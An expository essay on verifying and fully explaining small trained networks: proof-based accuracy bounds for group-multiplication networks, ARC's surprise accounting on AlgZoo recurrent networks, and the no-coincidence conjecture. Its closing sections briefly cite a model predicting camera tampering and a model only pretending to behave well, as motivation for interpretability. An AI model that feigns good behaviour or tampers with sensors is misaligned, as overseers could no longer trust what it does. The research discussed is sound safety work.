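In the new explanation, each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of corners of the four-dimensional shape, and all neurons of this kind share one direction in space. Each input shuffle determines where one of the two corners ends up, and the neuron is active if the first corner ends up further along the shared direction than the second. An active neuron lowers the score of every answer that would carry the second corner onto the first. If the right answer does this, the two corners end up in the same place and the neuron is inactive, so it can only lower the scores of wrong answers.

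The shape has five corners, so there are 25 ordered pairs, and the network needs at least one neuron for each. If every pair has a neuron and the shared direction is the same everywhere, the network treats all 14,400 inputs alike, so the right answer leads the others by the same margin on every input.

This account also explained something the first one had not, which is why the networks learn one of the shuffles' two basic four-dimensional representations much more often than the other. The common one needs 25 neurons because its smallest set of corners has five members. The other needs a set of ten, and therefore 100 neurons. The search for a complete explanation revealed something new about these networks, whereas Gross and colleagues had learned nothing qualitatively new about theirs from writing proofs.

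### The verifier

Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with verifiers that return a lower bound on accuracy. Such a verifier must be sound, meaning its result can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever explanation it receives. A false explanation can therefore only waste computation or produce a bound well below the true accuracy. Without this rule, someone could submit "this network is 100% accurate" as the explanation, and the verifier could return 100%.

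For the new explanation, the verifier takes as input a list that assigns each neuron a representation, corners and a direction. It first checks that the corners change places under all 120 shuffles, that the direction is the same throughout, and that each pair of corners has the same total weight. It then builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network treats all inputs alike, so running it once is enough to find the right answer's lead.

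The real network differs slightly from the idealised one. For each of the 14,400 inputs, the program computes a limit on how far these differences could reduce the lead. If the lead is larger than the limit, the real network must be right about that input too. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of inputs whose lead is larger than the limit.

The team wrote another verifier for the coset explanation. That explanation leaves much of each neuron's behaviour unspecified, so the program has to assume the worst case for the unspecified part. The work in both programs grows with the number of neurons times the square of the number of shuffles, whereas for brute force it grows with the cube.

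### Results for the 100 networks

All 100 networks answer almost every input correctly. With the new explanation, the verifier guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It took 0.75 seconds per network on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. The coset verifier couldn't guarantee more than 0% accuracy for any network. The team couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix explanation either, because that explanation doesn't cover what the ReLU neurons do.

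The bounds for the new explanation were mostly close to either 100% or 0%. Looking for reasons, the team found that 45 networks didn't fit the explanation. In some, the neurons don't share a single direction, so the argument that all inputs are alike fails. These networks have higher losses and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training reached a worse solution. In other networks, some pairs of corners have no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as the clock networks approximate an integral, but they don't claim to understand them.

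The average guarantee was 91.7% for the 55 networks that fit the explanation and 50.4% for all 100, so the guarantees for the other 45 must have been close to zero. Those 45 networks are still accurate, and they all have the patterns that the two earlier explanations rely on, so a researcher who checked only for those patterns would have considered all 100 explained. The failed proofs led the team to discover that its own explanation covered only about half of the networks.

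The explanation did less well on the other groups the team tried. It failed to fit 48% of networks trained on the permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the 60 even permutations of five objects.

The team also tried to bound the networks' loss, which depends on their confidence in their answers as well as on whether those answers are right. Two methods adapted from the accuracy proof gave no meaningful bounds, even for the networks with the best accuracy bounds, so they provide no useful guarantee about confidence.

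### Judging between rival explanations

Stander's team had supported the coset explanation by changing parts of the network and observing the effect. To find out how much such experiments can show, Wu and colleagues repeated them on 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the integers modulo 53 can't be usefully divided into cosets, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks. The table gives the networks' average accuracy after some of the changes.

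| Change to the network | Addition modulo 53 | Shuffles of five objects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.55% | 99.99% |
| Exchange the stored numbers for the first and second input | 3.85% | 1% |
| Reverse the sign of the stored numbers for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign for both inputs | 99.69% | 100% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 99.88% | 100% |

The effects are nearly the same, so these experiments can't distinguish a network that uses cosets from one that doesn't. The proofs did distinguish the explanations, because a verifier has to derive the accuracy from an explanation's description of the weights.

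The test needs a length limit because brute force would give all three explanations a perfect bound. Once both verifiers had to do less work than brute force, they could be judged by which gave the tighter bound.

A good bound is much stronger evidence than a bad one. Because the verifier is sound, a guarantee of 95% can't come from a misunderstanding, but a guarantee of 0% may mean only that the verifier is poor. Turning an informal explanation into a program involves many choices, and Wu and colleagues concede that their verifier for the coset explanation may have been too pessimistic. That explanation leaves out a constant that the networks add to each answer's score, which would have hurt its bounds, so to be fair the team trained extra networks without the constant. The bounds were still vacuous. But the team was testing a rival to its own explanation, and a verifier written by Stander's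 team would be more convincing.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the coset work as refuting the claim that networks use matrices for every group. But according to Wu's team, both accounts describe individual neurons correctly, and a set of stored numbers has the new pattern exactly when it has both of the old ones.

### Later work on the same tasks

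Most later work on these networks studies why training produces such regular structures, rather than how to shorten or tighten the proofs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) again find that output phases are twice the input phases, and they show how evenly spread phases make the neurons' errors cancel. The combined score is highest for the right answer, with smaller peaks at twice each input. For 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock, the main peak would be at 2 and the smaller ones at 6 and 10.

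The paper claims a "full mechanistic interpretation" of the networks. Its theory mostly replaces ReLU with squaring, which is easier to analyse, and the exact cancellation depends on evenly spread phases. In Yip's networks the bound is loose because the phases are uneven, so this theory doesn't remove the main obstacle to a tighter proof.

A second paper by He, Wang and colleagues, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), extends the theory to every finite group. It proves that in an idealised form of training, each neuron almost certainly ends up using a single basic representation. It also proves that the neuron's weights for the two inputs and the answers take a simple matching form, which Wu's team had observed in real networks. The theorem again assumes that the network uses squaring instead of ReLU, and that training covers every input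 and takes place in two separate stages. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) uses the statistics of the training data to study the same question for modular addition, and argues that earlier studies hadn't fully answered it.

Such theorems could save researchers work by showing which patterns to look for. They can't replace a verifier, because they describe what training tends to produce, while a safety claim is about one particular network. Wu's 100 networks had the same architecture and training data, yet 45 of them didn't fit the explanation.

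### What the proofs cost

The saving in computing time alone didn't justify writing the proofs. Wu's verifier saved about a second and a half per network, on a task where a laptop can check every input. The saving should grow with the size of the group, because the work of brute force grows faster than the verifier's. However, the formulas suggest a 120-fold difference for the permutations of five objects, and the measured difference was only threefold.

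The human effort was much greater. Yip and colleagues call their approach "highly labour intensive" and say it needs automated tools before it can have any practical use. Wu's team found its explanation after eight rounds of observation, starting from two published accounts and using a large body of existing group theory. No comparable theory exists for most of what a language model does.

Some of this effort doesn't have to be repeated for each network. Once Wu's team had its explanation, a program could fill in the details for a new network and the same verifier could check them. One step, in which the program groups similar neurons, was unreliable, so the team ran it several times for each network and kept the version with the best bound. This is safe because the verifier is sound, so no number of attempts can produce a bound above the true accuracy. By contrast, a researcher who tries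 many explanations and reports the highest percentage of loss recovered may have found only the one that best exploits the test.

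## Counting bits in recurrent networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters

Surprise accounting includes a rule for when an explanation is good enough, which proofs of accuracy lack. ARC's Boolean circuit was an easy test of that rule because Jacob Hilton had built it himself, and trained networks are a harder test. In January 2026, ARC released AlgZoo, a collection of small trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights), and reported how well it understood three of them.

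ARC thinks researchers who hope to explain networks completely have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who wants to explain a large language model completely would practically have to be able to explain the AlgZoo networks first.

For ARC, explaining a trained network means producing a mechanistic estimate of its performance, one deduced from the weights instead of from sampled runs. If a network has to choose between ten positions, someone who has done no analysis might estimate its accuracy at 10%, which is already a mechanistic estimate, though a very crude one. ARC uses "full understanding" to mean that the total surprise of an estimate is no greater than the number of bits of optimization used to select the model.

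The total again adds the surprise in the results of any checks or calculations in the estimate to the surprise that remains about the network's accuracy afterwards. The behaviour here is a single number rather than the list of 256 outputs in the circuit example, so there is no need to add up surprise over inputs. But someone still has to decide how precisely the estimate must predict that number.

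### Networks that read one number at a time

The task for all three networks is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 4, 9, 1, the right answer is the first position. The numbers are independent draws from a bell curve centred on 0, so about half of them are negative.

The networks are recurrent, which means that they read the sequence one number at a time and update a short list of values, the hidden neurons, after each. Every neuron computes a weighted sum of the newest number and the previous values of all the neurons, then applies ReLU:

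new values = ReLU(*W*<sub>hh</sub> × old values + *W*<sub>hi</sub> × newest number)

The weights in *W*<sub>hh</sub> and *W*<sub>hi</sub> are the same at every step. After the last number, a third set of weights turns the neurons' values into a score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With *d* neurons and *n* numbers, the network has *d* + *d*² + *nd* weights.

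| Neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Weights | Accuracy | Bits in the weights, at 32 each | Fully understood, according to ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 320 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 1,024 | More or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 13,824 | No |

The bits in the weights are the upper limit on the bits of optimization.

### Ten weights and about 40 bits

With only two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC first rescales the network so that both input weights have a size of 1. This doesn't change the outputs, because ARC multiplies all the weights that determine a neuron's value by a positive constant and divides the weights that later use this value by the same constant. One neuron then receives each number as it is, and the other receives it with its sign reversed.

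The method is easiest to see in a perfect version of the network that ARC built by hand, in which every weight is +1 or −1. If the numbers are 5 and 3, the two neurons hold 5 and 0 after the first number. At the next step the first neuron computes −5 + 3 = −2, which ReLU turns into 0, and the second computes 5 − 3 = 2. The output weights then give the first position a score of −2 and the second a score of 2, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3. For any two numbers *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second position's score exceeds the first's by 2(*x*₀ − *x*₁).

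The trained network has the same pattern of signs but weights of different sizes. Each neuron is either on or off, so the difference between the two scores always has the form

Δ = *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁

where the positive coefficients *a*₀ and *a*₁ depend on which neurons are on. If one plots *x*₀ against *x*₁, the plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, each with its own pair of coefficients. Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line *x*₀ = *x*₁. ARC compares *a*₀ with *a*₁ in each of them and concludes that Δ has the right sign throughout.

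The line runs through the other two wedges, where the network can only be right if *a*₀ and *a*₁ are almost equal. They differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, so the network switches its answer along a line that is off by about 1/4,096 radians on each side of the origin. In total, it is wrong across about 1/2,048 radians out of a full circle of 2π. The bell curve makes every direction equally likely, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the rate ARC measured.

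| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights in *W*<sub>hh</sub> is larger or smaller than 1 | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four wedges away from the line | 4 |
| That the coefficients nearly match in the two wedges on the line (11 bits each) | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Rescaling adds no surprise because it works whatever the weights are. Deducing the six wedges from the signs and sizes adds none either. The calculation is almost exact, so the accuracy adds almost no surprise. ARC thinks it plausible that 40 bits matches the optimization that went into the network, so it is "relatively comfortable" claiming full understanding.

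Two observations shorten the explanation slightly. In each of the four wedges away from the line, only one neuron is on at the end, and the ratio of *a*₀ to *a*₁ is then the size of one of the four weights in *W*<sub>hh</sub>. ARC had already checked whether each of these is larger or smaller than 1, so comparing the coefficients adds no new information, and the total falls to 36 bits. The answer also depends only on the difference between the two scores, so the explanation needs the signs of two differences between output weights instead of the signs of all four output weights. This reduces the total to 34 bits.

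The six bits show, as the 23 bits of the Boolean circuit did, that an apparent match doesn't rule out a shorter explanation, though they make no difference to how well anyone understands this network.

### Checking region by region in deeper networks

ARC describes its analysis of the ten-weight network as "pretty 'brute force'", since it goes through the wedges one by one. The number of such regions grows exponentially with depth, which in a recurrent network is the length of the sequence. The two-neuron network has two regions after one number and six after two. If each further number also tripled the count, there would be 39,366 regions after ten numbers. Even at 1 bit per region, the explanation would contain nearly three times as much surprise as the 13,824 bits in the weights of the largest of the three networks. That network also has 16 neurons that can switch on and off, so its regions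 could multiply much faster.

These checks can contain more bits than the weights, even though the weights determine the result of every check, because ARC counts the result of a calculation as surprising if nobody had a reason to expect it. The digits of a square root can be surprising in this sense, although they couldn't have come out differently. A short argument that makes a result predictable removes the surprise, as with the four redundant comparisons. To explain a deep network within its budget of bits, a researcher would need such arguments to cover huge numbers of regions at once.

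Symmetry can provide some of them. In ARC's hand-built network for two numbers, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the two neurons' values and reverses the sign of Δ. Anything true in one wedge is therefore true in the opposite one, so checking half of the wedges is enough. Trained networks tend to have such symmetries only approximately, and noticing that two weights nearly agree adds surprise. Using a symmetry is still worthwhile if a few near-equalities between weights remove the need to check many regions.

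ARC used approximate symmetries to analyse the 32-weight network, whose task is to find the second-largest of three numbers. Hilton's *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models*, notes that accompany AlgZoo, gives two estimates of the network's accuracy. The estimates use different symmetries and different amounts of computation, and are roughly as efficient as estimating the accuracy from random test runs. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" fully understands this network but says that this is less clear than for the smaller one.

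As with the smaller network, the analysis helped ARC build a better version by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99% compared with 98.5% for the trained network. This is good evidence that ARC has understood the method the network approximates. It's weaker evidence that ARC has understood the trained network itself, which makes errors because it departs from that method.

### Five of the sixteen neurons

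The 432-weight network's task is to find the second-largest of ten numbers. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC searched for neurons with a recognisable function. After rescaling, it found five that receive hardly any input from the rest of the network. The table shows the values these neurons would take as the network processes the invented sequence 3, 7, 5, 6 if their weights were exactly the round numbers they approximate.

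| Newest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number up to the previous step, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or 0 if all the numbers have been negative. The weights that update the two neurons are very simple. At each step, neuron 2 is set to the sum of the two old values, and neuron 4 subtracts that sum from the newest number and applies ReLU.

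Neuron 7 holds the largest number minus the newest. Neurons 6 and 1 hold the same difference, except that neuron 6 leaves out the number just before the newest and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. In the last row, neuron 6 leaves out the 5, so its value is the largest of 3, 7 and 6, minus 6, which is 1. Neuron 1 leaves out the 7, so the 6 is the largest number left and the value is 0.

Leaving out one number at a time is useful for this task because the maximum of the remaining numbers changes only when the largest is left out, and it then equals the second-largest. ARC extended the pattern by hand and built a network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maximums. It is 99% accurate and needs 22 neurons, six more than the trained network.

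ARC considers this explanation incomplete, for three reasons. Most of the remaining 11 neurons are densely connected to one another, so they don't separate into small circuits as the first five do. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one. Finally, the weights are only approximately round numbers, and ARC hasn't worked out how the resulting errors build up, which matters more as the neurons become more complicated.

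So ARC has no adequate estimate of this network's accuracy. It can't use the hand-built network's 99% accuracy, because the trained network is wrong 4.7% of the time, nearly five times as often. Many interpretability papers would probably present five neurons with clear roles and a working reconstruction of the algorithm as a success. ARC's stricter standard requires the explanation to predict how often the network fails.

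ARC expects that a good estimate would have to combine this search for features with the symmetry arguments it used on the smaller networks, mostly with an algorithm rather than by hand. It has challenged other researchers to find a method that estimates the accuracy at least as well as random test runs using the same amount of compute. ARC would consider this a major breakthrough, although it expects full understanding to be even harder. A guess of 95% would be nearly right for this network, so the method also has to work when ARC adds noise to the weights, or on networks trained with different random seeds.

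### Attempts by readers

Two readers of ARC's post tried to explain the 432-weight network and described their progress in the comments. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, the first three of which ARC had already identified. The values of these neurons depended almost entirely on the largest and second-largest numbers so far, multiplied by coefficients that changed with the time since the largest had appeared. This formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in their values, though closer to 95% for some subsets. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this behaviour and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

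The other reader, Martin Keane, went further. He found that removing almost any part of the network badly reduced its accuracy, so the 11 unexplained neurons can't be just noise. He then set every input except the two largest to zero, and the network became 100% accurate. With only two nonzero inputs, its hidden values move along a spiral from step to step, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A second pattern, about a quarter as large, indicates whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest.

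Hilton asked whether Keane could turn this into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy. He thought Keane was getting close but pointed out that Keane would have to deduce correlations from the weights instead of observing them in test runs. For example, an explanation that relies on a measured correlation of 0.92 between two patterns of activity already contains information from sampled behaviour.

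Keane's next attempt made more use of the weights. Keane worked out which neurons are on at each step after a large input and found that the sequence is quite stable. Once this sequence is known, every ReLU amounts to multiplying by 0 or 1, so the remaining steps combine into one matrix computable from the weights. Each of the 90 possible pairs of positions for the two largest numbers has its own matrix.

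This method still covers only inputs in which the other eight numbers are zero. The network makes no mistakes on those inputs, so all of its errors must involve the numbers that Keane removed. An explanation of the simplified case can show how the network usually gets the right answer, but it would predict 100% accuracy instead of 95.3%.

In a later comment, Hilton recalled no work specifically on these networks in the previous six months apart from the readers' comments. He called the progress in those comments "fairly marginal" and said that "we are not much closer" to meeting the challenge. His assessment excluded other ARC research that isn't specific to these networks but might eventually help.

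### Measuring the bits of optimization

The claim to fully understand the ten-weight network depends on a target that ARC didn't measure. ARC argues that training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal in the two wedges on the line, which accounts for 22 of the 40 bits. This is reasonable, but it infers the target from the explanation. If every surprising fact in an explanation counts as something training had to achieve, the target will almost automatically match the explanation's total. The only independent figure is the limit of 320 bits, which is eight times that total and would also allow much worse explanations.

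The explanation only has to account for the network's accuracy, but training also adjusted its confidence, because it minimised the loss, with a small penalty for large weights. ARC ignores this difference because loss and accuracy are closely related. It could matter for a count in bits, since any optimization of confidence would raise the target without making the accuracy harder to explain.

For a network this small, one could measure the optimization needed for its accuracy directly, by drawing ten weights at random many times and counting how often the error rate is at most 1 in 13,000. If the answer is 40 bits, about one network in a trillion would be accurate enough. A computer could make that many draws, because calculating each network's error rate takes only a few operations. The result would depend on the distribution used to draw the weights, but not on the explanation.

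Random drawing would almost never succeed for larger networks. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a way to estimate the probability without waiting for a success. They start from the trained network and move its weights in a random direction until its behaviour differs from the original by more than a fixed tolerance. The distances they can move in many such directions indicate the size of the region of networks that behave alike. They then convert to bits the probability that weights drawn from the distribution used to start training fall in this region.

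A region's volume is hard to estimate by random sampling because it depends on the distance to the region's edge raised to the power of the number of weights. In a network with 432 weights, a direction in which the edge is 10% further away counts for about 8 × 10¹⁷ times as much. Rare directions therefore make up nearly all of the volume, and a random sample almost certainly misses them. According to Scherlis and Belrose, the simple version of the method typically gives a volume "millions of orders of magnitude too small". They improve it by favouring directions in which the network's behaviour changes slowly, which they find using information that common training algorithms already collect, and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

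Even the improved estimate is often only a lower bound on the volume, and therefore an upper bound on the number of bits. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million. That is about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights. Storing the weights at 32 bits each takes only about 1 billion bits, so this estimate is no improvement on ARC's crude limit. The method may have underestimated the volume, and the starting distribution also makes large weights very improbable, so a trained weight can carry more than 32 bits of surprise.

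The region also contains networks that behave like this one, including its mistakes, whereas ARC needs to know how hard it was to achieve a certain accuracy. Many networks outside the region may be just as accurate. Some are the same network with its neurons in a different order, and 16 neurons have about 2⁴⁴ orders. Scherlis and Belrose find that their measure rises during the training of language models and is higher for networks that generalise badly, as one would expect from a measure of complexity. That makes it useful for comparing networks, but the stopping rule requires the correct number of bits for a single network.

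Another approach starts from minimum description length and asks how many bits it takes to specify a network precisely enough to encode a dataset with it. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that for a dataset of *n* examples there is a code in which this takes approximately

λ log₂ *n*

bits, under certain assumptions about the data. The number λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the region of equally good networks shrinks as one tightens the tolerance. If every weight matters independently, λ is half the number of weights, and the formula becomes the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion. In neural networks λ is usually smaller, because many changes to the weights have little or no effect on the outputs.

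Urdshals and colleagues estimated λ for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and compared it with how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a fixed amount. Models with a higher λ were harder to compress. When they compressed models by storing each weight less precisely, the relationship was nearly linear over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so this agreement is a useful check on the estimates, but it doesn't establish the total number of bits, because a linear relationship only shows that the two quantities rise together.

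Only six numbers affect the outputs of ARC's ten-weight network: the four rescaled weights in *W*<sub>hh</sub> and the two differences between output weights. If all six matter independently, λ is 3, and the formula gives a rough estimate of 40 bits for 10,000 examples, which is the total that ARC reached, and 60 bits for a million. The formula also leaves out a constant that could easily be as large as the difference between these estimates. ARC's explanation would match the target for 10,000 examples and beat it for a million, and the network can generate as many examples as anyone wants.

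## Whether a short enough explanation always exists

ARC's stopping rule is useless for a network that has no explanation short enough to meet it. The search never ends, and the researcher can't tell whether a short enough explanation doesn't exist or just hasn't been found. Nobody knows which is true of the unexplained neurons in the 432-weight network. ARC's belief that a short enough explanation always exists comes from an idea about coincidences in mathematics.

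### Coincidences that need a reason

In 2019 the mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed the no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. One example concerns prime numbers, which (apart from 2) leave a remainder of either 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Gabriel Wu reports that, counting upwards through the first 10,000 primes, those with remainder 3 fall behind those with remainder 1 only once, which would have about a 1% chance if a coin toss decided each prime's remainder. Mathematicians understand informally why primes with remainder 3 tend to lead, but their proofs assume strong versions of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

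The principle applies only to surprising facts. Wu checked that the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones. There is probably no explanation of this shorter than the calculation, but none is needed because the fact had about a 50% chance of being true.

Hilton separates the two cases by counting bits. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility, there are 1,024 such possibilities, and if each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck. A coincidence that someone used *n* bits to pick out needs a reason only if its probability is much lower than 1 in 2ⁿ. The stopping rule relies on similar reasoning, except that training picks out the coincidence.

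### The conjecture about random circuits

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute. ARC worked out a precise version in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits with 3*n* wires, in which every gate turns three bits into three bits and never gives the same output for two different inputs. The random circuits Neyman suggests have *n*² layers of *n* gates, with the wires assigned to gates at random and each gate drawn from the 40,320 possible ones.

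The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end this way. If the circuit scrambles its inputs like a random shuffle, each has a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ of producing such an output, so the chance that none of them does is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For *n* = 20, each of about a trillion inputs has about a one-in-a-million chance of being a hit, so the expected number of hits is about a million. Finding none would be about 1.5 million bits of surprise. Specifying one of these circuits takes only about 230,000 bits, so even someone who searched all of them shouldn't expect to find one with the property by chance.

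Some circuits do have it. A circuit that reverses every bit turns final zeros into final ones, so it never produces a hit. The estimate is wrong for such circuits because they aren't like random shuffles, and the conjecture is that every exception has some structure of this kind that one can point out briefly. Formally, there is a program that receives a circuit and a string of advice, runs in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

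- For every circuit with the property, some string of polynomial length makes the program accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no string makes it accept.

The 99% is important because if the program had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this equality means that whenever no input makes a circuit do a certain thing, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists, including those at ARC, think the two are not equal.

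With 99%, the program can accept some circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits alone and scrambles the rest. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the scrambled part matter, so the chance of no hits rises to about 1/e, or 37%. The program has to accept the 37% of these circuits that have the property, and unless something else distinguishes them, it will also accept the other 63%. An explanation in this sense shows that the property wouldn't be an outrageous coincidence, but it doesn't prove that the circuit has it.

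"Polynomial length" is also too loose a threshold, since it would allow an explanation a billion times as long as the circuit. Neyman suspects that a length nearly proportional to the circuit's size is enough, and this stronger claim would be much more useful for judging explanations.

### Evidence for and against the conjecture

ARC first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input. It abandoned this version partly because deep random circuits often ignore their inputs, so a constant output isn't surprising. A program could also test a few inputs and accept if the output was always 1, without any explanation.

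In another early version, the coincidence was a random network of points and lines containing far too many triangles. ARC proved that a fast checker exists for this version, and two other researchers extended the proof to other polygons. But according to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC found the reason uninteresting and moved to circuits because they allow many more kinds of structure.

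The evidence on reversible circuits is limited. Neyman reports that ARC has experimented with small circuits that have the property, and that their structure is obvious at a glance. The conjecture depends on whether this remains true of large circuits. Neyman also says that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* argues that the conjecture is stronger than it seems. Its author proves that, under an extra assumption, a checker that rejects 99% of the circuits without the property could be improved to reject any share below 100%, though its running time and the length of the advice may grow very quickly as the share approaches 100%. The author is inclined to think the conjecture is false. ARC's researchers replied that the stronger version also seems plausible to them, and that they don't see why the extra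 assumption should hold.

A more philosophical objection is that most mathematical facts have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, a simple program may stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. ARC answers that such facts are rarely surprising once one counts the similar programs. The critic wasn't persuaded, because every formal proof system has true statements whose shortest proofs are extremely long, and he expected informal arguments to have the same limitation.

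The conjecture will probably stay open for a long time. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true, so disproving it would also prove that NP and coNP differ, which would settle the famous open problem of whether P = NP. A critic also can't disprove it by producing a family of unexplained circuits and proving that they have the property, because the proof would be a short explanation of them. A disproof would have to show that such circuits exist without identifying any. If the conjecture is true, Neyman expects it to be unprovable from the standard axioms of mathematics, since it seems impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck.

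### Random neural networks as a test bed

Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) ask when a neural network with random weights behaves like a random function, to establish what would count as a coincidence in such a network.

The answer depends on the function each neuron applies. Each layer changes the correlation between two different inputs. With ReLU, a correlation of 0.5 becomes about 0.61 after one layer and 0.68 after two, and it approaches 1 as layers are added. A deep random ReLU network therefore treats all inputs nearly alike. If the network subtracts ReLU's average over a bell curve, about 0.4, from the output of every ReLU, the correlation instead falls from 0.5 to about 0.43 and then 0.36, and eventually approaches 0. Dunbar and Aaronson show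 that, in very wide networks with suitably scaled weights, the correlation approaches 0 exactly when the function isn't linear and its average over a bell curve is zero.

They propose a version of the conjecture for such networks, in which the coincidence is that no input of *n* values, each +1 or −1, gives *n* negative outputs. They don't take a position on whether it is true, but I don't think it can be as stated. There are 2ⁿ such inputs, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving only negative outputs, so a random network has on average one input that does. About 37% of random networks would have none, and no checker can accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. Looking at only half of the outputs would fix this, because the expected number of inputs that make all of those outputs negative would then be 2 to the power of *n*/2.

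Other researchers have proved that the outputs of reversible circuits are independent except for an exponentially small error. But Dunbar and Aaronson's bound on the error for neural networks shrinks much more slowly as the network gets wider, so it is harder to be sure that a very rare event is as rare as it looks.

### Finding an explanation during training

Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a short explanation exists and that a program can check it, not that anyone can find it. Wu considers someone who builds a circuit with the property, perhaps by adding a special rule for inputs that end in zeros, and then scrambles it with a cryptographic technique that hides how it was built. The original circuit and the random choices used in the scrambling still form a short explanation, because a checker could repeat the scrambling and compare the results. But someone who has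 only the scrambled circuit probably can't find this explanation in a reasonable time.

AI developers are in a better position because they can watch a network being trained. ARC founder Paul Christiano bases his hopes on this in ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*. He gives the example of a model that often predicts that a smiling face will appear on a camera. An adequate explanation has to distinguish cases where the model predicts a face because a person is standing there from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera.

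Christiano begins with the hope that an explanation needs no more parameters than the model. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so an explanation of one of its behaviours would need at most 175 billion. No human could understand an explanation that large. But if developers found models by trying every possible set of weights, finding the explanation the same way would take no longer than finding the model. Real training changes the weights a little at a time, so the argument has to hold at each step. Given a good explanation of the current model, the change needed to explain the next one should be no larger than the change in the model. A random network has nothing to explain, so the explanation can start empty.

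Christiano then gives a counterexample to his starting point. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to rules that take about 200 bits to write down. A regularity in the grid might depend on a moving pattern of 250 cells, so its explanation would be longer than the rules. But such a pattern can cause a noticeable regularity only if it often arises by chance from random cells. A search that uses as much computation as running the grid should therefore find it. Christiano's revised conjecture is that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model.

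He had found no clear counterexample to this, but he admits that there is "no simple intuitive story" for why finding explanations should be feasible. He calls whether finding them is feasible the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk. If it isn't feasible, he adds, alignment may have a deeper problem, and it might also be impossible to train a classifier to distinguish real faces from tampered cameras, even with perfectly labelled examples.

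The stepwise argument seems reasonable to me, but it depends on updating the explanation throughout training. If the explanation misses structure as it forms, that structure may be as hard to find later as it would be in a finished network. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, notes that a company may be building on a base model it trained years ago, with nobody explaining the early steps at the time. He believed that ARC considered this possibly fatal to the plan, and that it might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

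### Facts that come from the world

Matolcsi's main objection, which he published in 2025 after leaving ARC, is that some of what a language model does has no explanation inside the model. Given the prompt "Barack", GPT-2 continues with "Obama". The weights show how it produces this word, but not why the word is usually right. That depends on who won an election in 2008, which depends on earlier events. None of this history is in GPT-2, so within the model it is a brute fact that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack".

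A method for explaining language models therefore has to accept some facts without explanation, and Matolcsi sees no principled way to decide which. If researchers accept the observed regularity that the model behaves well whenever they ask it to, they have explained nothing relevant to safety, because a model that is only pretending to behave well would fit it too.

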